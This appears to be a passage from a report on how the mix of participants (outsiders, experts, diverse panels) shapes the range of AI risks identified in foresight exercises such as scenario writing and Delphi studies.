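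Mixing levels of expertise can also reduce the number of ideas a group produces. In an experiment described in *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, groups with little expertise produced 33.5 ideas on average, while mixed groups produced 21.3. Perhaps the novices held back because they knew others in the group had more expertise. The result concerns the number of ideas, not their range, but it suggests that one nurse among five AI researchers may not speak freely.

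*Effects of Racial Diversity on Complex Thinking in College Students* reports an experiment with 357 students at three universities. The researchers varied whether a discussion group included someone of a different race (Black or White) and someone with a different opinion. Students thought both kinds of minority member contributed something new. Their presence also generally increased integrative complexity, the degree to which people recognise several sides of an issue and connect them.

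Students' impressions are weak evidence that the contributions were new, because people may expect someone who looks different to say something different. The effect on complex thinking is more useful to planners, because a person who can see several sides of an issue should find it easier to write a scenario in which their own expectations are wrong.

### Who foresaw what about AI in the news

In the most relevant study, *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited residents of European Union countries online and paid each of them £11 to write a scenario, in the form of a story of about 300 words, showing how generative AI might harm the news environment within five years. Three groups of 52 people took part: ordinary news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and people who worked in information technology.

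The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that a language model had probably written. In the remaining 119, they identified 50 impacts, from job losses and misinformation to addiction and copyright disputes. They also recorded which groups had raised each impact, so readers can work out how many of the 50 each group raised.

| Group | Stories | Impacts raised, out of 50 | Impacts that no other group raised |
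|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |

The three groups had only nine of the 50 impacts in common, including job losses, misinformation and political polarisation. No group raised more than two thirds of the total. The news consumers raised the most impacts in the fewest stories, and the content creators, who knew the industry best, raised the fewest impacts. The two professional groups raised 39 impacts between them, and the consumers added the other 11, including harm to mental health and people giving up on the news.

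There are three reasons to be cautious about reading these figures as strong support for inviting outsiders. First, some of the differences would have appeared by chance. If only one person mentioned an impact, it can appear in only one group. If two people mentioned it, there is a one-in-three chance that both came from the same group, even if the groups think exactly alike. To allow for this, researchers could assign the 119 stories to three groups at random thousands of times and see how often 20 or more impacts appear in only one group. They could also compare the mixed sample with 119 stories by news consumers alone, which might have covered just as much.

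The instructions may also have caused some of the differences. Kieslich and colleagues asked consumers to write about a news consumer, content creators about a content creator, and developers about a developer. Stories about people reading the news naturally involve more anxiety and mistrust than stories about people writing software. If the choice of main character explains the differences, the ministry officials could get much of the benefit if each wrote three stories about different people.

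Finally, people don't write down everything they know in a single task. No content creators raised copyright as a harm in their stories, but when the researchers asked what could reduce the risks, content creators mentioned copyright protection especially often.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) also suggests that the question affects which risks people name. When participants were asked only to name risks, they mostly mentioned effects on society and culture. After reading specific scenarios in which AI failed, they also mentioned financial losses, physical injury, bad information and violations of rights. The scenarios may have supplied some of these ideas. Still, organisers who find a gap in a list of risks should try a different question as well as different people.

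The sample in the news study was not very diverse in other ways. About 89 percent of the 119 writers were white, and 71 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Kieslich and colleagues noticed that some Polish writers connected AI with Russia's war against Ukraine, for example through disinformation, but the study had too few people from each country to test such differences properly.

Two later studies built on the news study. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers had a language model write stories about particular harms in the United States in 2029, then used the stories to study how people thought regulation would change the outcome. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public read a story, then named four organisations or groups that could prevent the harm and suggested what each should do.

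Both studies started with a known harm, so they could not reveal harms missing from the original list. In the second, the researchers also narrowed the range of responses by setting aside suggestions that could not become policy, such as families and friends holding interventions for people addicted to AI-generated content. Policymakers may have no use for that idea, but ordinary people are well placed to think of such responses.

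### Delphi panels

Planners often consult experts through a Delphi study, a method that RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the other answers and often the reasons for them, and then answer again. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous expert has less influence than in a meeting.

The choice of experts affects the result. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, a review of medical studies, notes that ratings differ between specialties and between mixed and single-specialty panels. Förster and von der Gracht (2014), in *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, compared a company's own staff with outsiders and found several significant differences in how they judged the future.

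Opinions and values may matter as much as profession. In a Delphi study on the future of transport, Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014, *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*) found that panellists' values significantly affected how often they gave extreme answers, while expertise mattered mainly in combination with other characteristics. A panel of engineers, lawyers and economists could therefore be one-sided if its members all had similar values.

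These differences are in ratings, however, and a panel can disagree strongly about a list without adding anything to it. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical researchers should measure, notes that there has been little research on how a panel's make-up affects the performance of a Delphi study.

Medical researchers have run randomised trials on how seeing other groups' ratings affects people's own. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, asked 185 patients and 126 health professionals to rate how essential they considered each of 67 items related to oesophageal cancer surgery. Before the second round, some participants saw only their own group's ratings, while others saw both groups'. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*,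 examined how such feedback changed people's ratings and agreement between the groups.

This design works for setting priorities but can't show whether patients would have thought of anything missing from the list of 67 items. To find out, researchers would have to ask patients and professionals to write separate lists from scratch, then count what each group added.

Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, tested whether a large and varied panel overwhelms its members, as organisers sometimes worry. In the study, 252 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Each then read 6 to 18 answers with reasons, as if from the other members of a panel of 7 to 19. In some conditions everyone on the same side gave versions of one argument, and in others they gave three different arguments between them.

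Participants rated the workload at about 53 on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to ratings for ordinary computer tasks. Larger panels did not increase it, and greater variety raised it noticeably only in panels of 19, by about 7 points. Adding different opinions to a Delphi panel therefore seems to create little extra work for participants. However, three arguments per side is modest diversity, and long questionnaires about AI in 2035 would take more effort than ten short questions.

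### Why groups leave knowledge unused

A diverse group can know a great deal that its members never discuss. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. Most groups chose someone else when each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths, even though together the members knew all of them.

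Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which group members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know. But groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to come up.

Suppose each of the six ministry officials has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all six has an 88 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁶), but a fact known to only one has a 30 percent chance. The officials are therefore more likely to discuss facts they all already know. Inviting a more varied group makes this problem worse, because more facts are known to only one member.

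This is another reason for people to write separate lists before they meet, as nominal groups do. Separate lists should make better use of diversity than discussion does, but none of the experiments above compared diverse and similar people using both methods.

Distrust can also keep a group from benefiting from its differences. According to social identity theory, which Wallrich and colleagues summarise, people tend to favour those they see as part of their own group. In a 2021 review, Triana and colleagues found that teams with more varied personalities, values and cultures had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and less constructive teamwork (−0.13), although they performed no worse overall.

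The risk is greater when several differences coincide. If three of the officials are young engineers from the digital ministry and the other three are older lawyers from the justice ministry, any disagreement about regulation can look like a dispute between two camps. If each ministry had sent both engineers and lawyers of various ages, the officials would have had more reasons to see each other as colleagues.

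Some friction in communication is useful. Wallrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who find it harder to communicate have to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. For example, a lawyer who asks engineers what "aligned" means may discover that they disagree about it.

In 2012 Inga Hoever and colleagues tested a remedy called perspective-taking, in which people try to see a task as their colleagues see it. Teams of three had to write a creative plan for a theatre. In some teams, members had different roles with different information and priorities, while in others all members had the same ones. The diverse teams wrote more creative plans than the uniform teams only when the researchers told them to take each other's perspectives. Diverse teams given this instruction also exchanged and discussed more of their information.

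The experiment supports telling people explicitly to use their differences, because putting them in one room was not enough. But the researchers created the differences by assigning roles, so the participants had no history of distrust to overcome. The teams also produced a single plan, and perspective-taking might be less useful for making a list, where members don't need to combine their views.

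Another possible remedy is psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without ridicule or punishment. Some studies suggest that it helps diverse teams, but others have mixed results, and Wallrich and colleagues found too few measurements to tell whether it does. They found that diversity was more positively linked to performance in countries where people are less accepting of large differences in power, which they take as a sign that teams should share authority. In the ministry, the most senior official could speak last, and the facilitator could remove names from the lists before anyone discussed them.

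### Who takes part in AI exercises

One of the largest recent panels on AI risk was mostly Western. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. Of those who answered questions about their background, 43.1 percent were in North America, 36.0 percent in Europe, 8.1 percent in Asia and 0.9 percent in Africa. About 68 percent were men. Universities employed 44.9 percent, and companies developing the most advanced AI employed 4.0 percent.

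A figure of 0.9 percent means two or three people. If one in ten experts in Africa would think of a risk that nobody elsewhere would notice, inviting two of them would give a 19 percent chance that at least one raises it, while inviting twenty would give an 88 percent chance. One or two invitations may make a list of participants look global without adding much to the range of risks raised.

Even a more varied panel would have had little chance to widen the range in this study, because the experts rated 24 categories of risk drawn up by earlier researchers. The categories are broad, summarising 1,725 risks from 74 previous classifications. The form also limited what experts could express. One category covered the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale applied directly to an AI system. Experts found it hard to adapt the scale, and several said their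 ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of the risk's importance.

Other exercises had narrower groups of participants. The players in RAND's four Robot Insurgency games were analysts and current and former US officials. That makes sense for rehearsing advice to an American president, but these players are less likely to have known how the same crisis would look to a government in Nairobi or Jakarta, or to a warehouse worker whose robots had stopped.

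*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes an attempt to involve young, frequent chatbot users from outside the United States and Europe, a group that AI risk research has largely overlooked. Of the 40 participants, 15 identified as Middle Eastern or North African, 10 as Asian, 8 as white and 4 as Black. Half used chatbots several times a day. The participants worked in teams, using a futures wheel to trace the consequences of an initial set of risks.

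Teams that started with risks generated by a simulation of AI agents identified more indirect consequences than teams that started with risks suggested by practitioners. The study had no similar group of Americans or Europeans, so it can't show how much the participants' backgrounds contributed.

Organisers usually describe participants by employer and country, which is a poor guide to their views on AI risk. The transport study by Spickermann and colleagues is a reason to ask about those views before choosing a panel. The ministry could ask 40 candidates how soon they expect AI to do most office work and how dangerous they think it will be, then invite some with each combination of answers.

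AI could supply some of the perspectives a group lacks. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) points out that scenario teams usually rely on small, hand-picked groups of experts, whose agreement may reflect the majority's views or group dynamics. It proposes simulating the experts with AI and demonstrates the method on Germany's energy transition. Rerunning a simulated panel takes little extra effort, but language models tend to give similar answers, so the panel might look more varied than it is.

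### Outsiders and experts

Kieslich and colleagues object to relying on experts alone. They cite research showing that expert foresight is prone to bias, and argue that the people who choose the questions also determine which harms are identified. The effects of AI depend on how people use it in their daily lives, and a teacher or a carer may know more about that than a software developer.

The usual reply is that outsiders lack the technical knowledge to tell possible futures from impossible ones. The news study provides some support for this too. None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts regularly raise, although the instructions to write about the news may have led people away from the subject. Kieslich and colleagues accept that some of the stories may be technically, legally or socially implausible, and note that a total ban on generative AI tools,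 for example, could conflict with freedom of expression. They conclude that public participation should complement expert assessments, not replace them.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different steps. When planners are collecting ideas, a mistaken suggestion from an outsider wastes a few minutes. Mistakes in a consistency check do more harm, so planners need someone who understands the technology for that step. They may also need someone who understands hospitals or courts, because an AI researcher is an outsider on those subjects.

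Experts can still discard outsiders' suggestions when the work is divided this way. Suppose a nurse writes that patients will use AI to send hospitals thousands of detailed complaints, and that doctors will spend their evenings answering them. An engineer may think this too trivial for a list that includes superintelligence. The facilitator could ask him to write down which fact or other development the suggestion contradicts, and keep it on the list if he can't name one.
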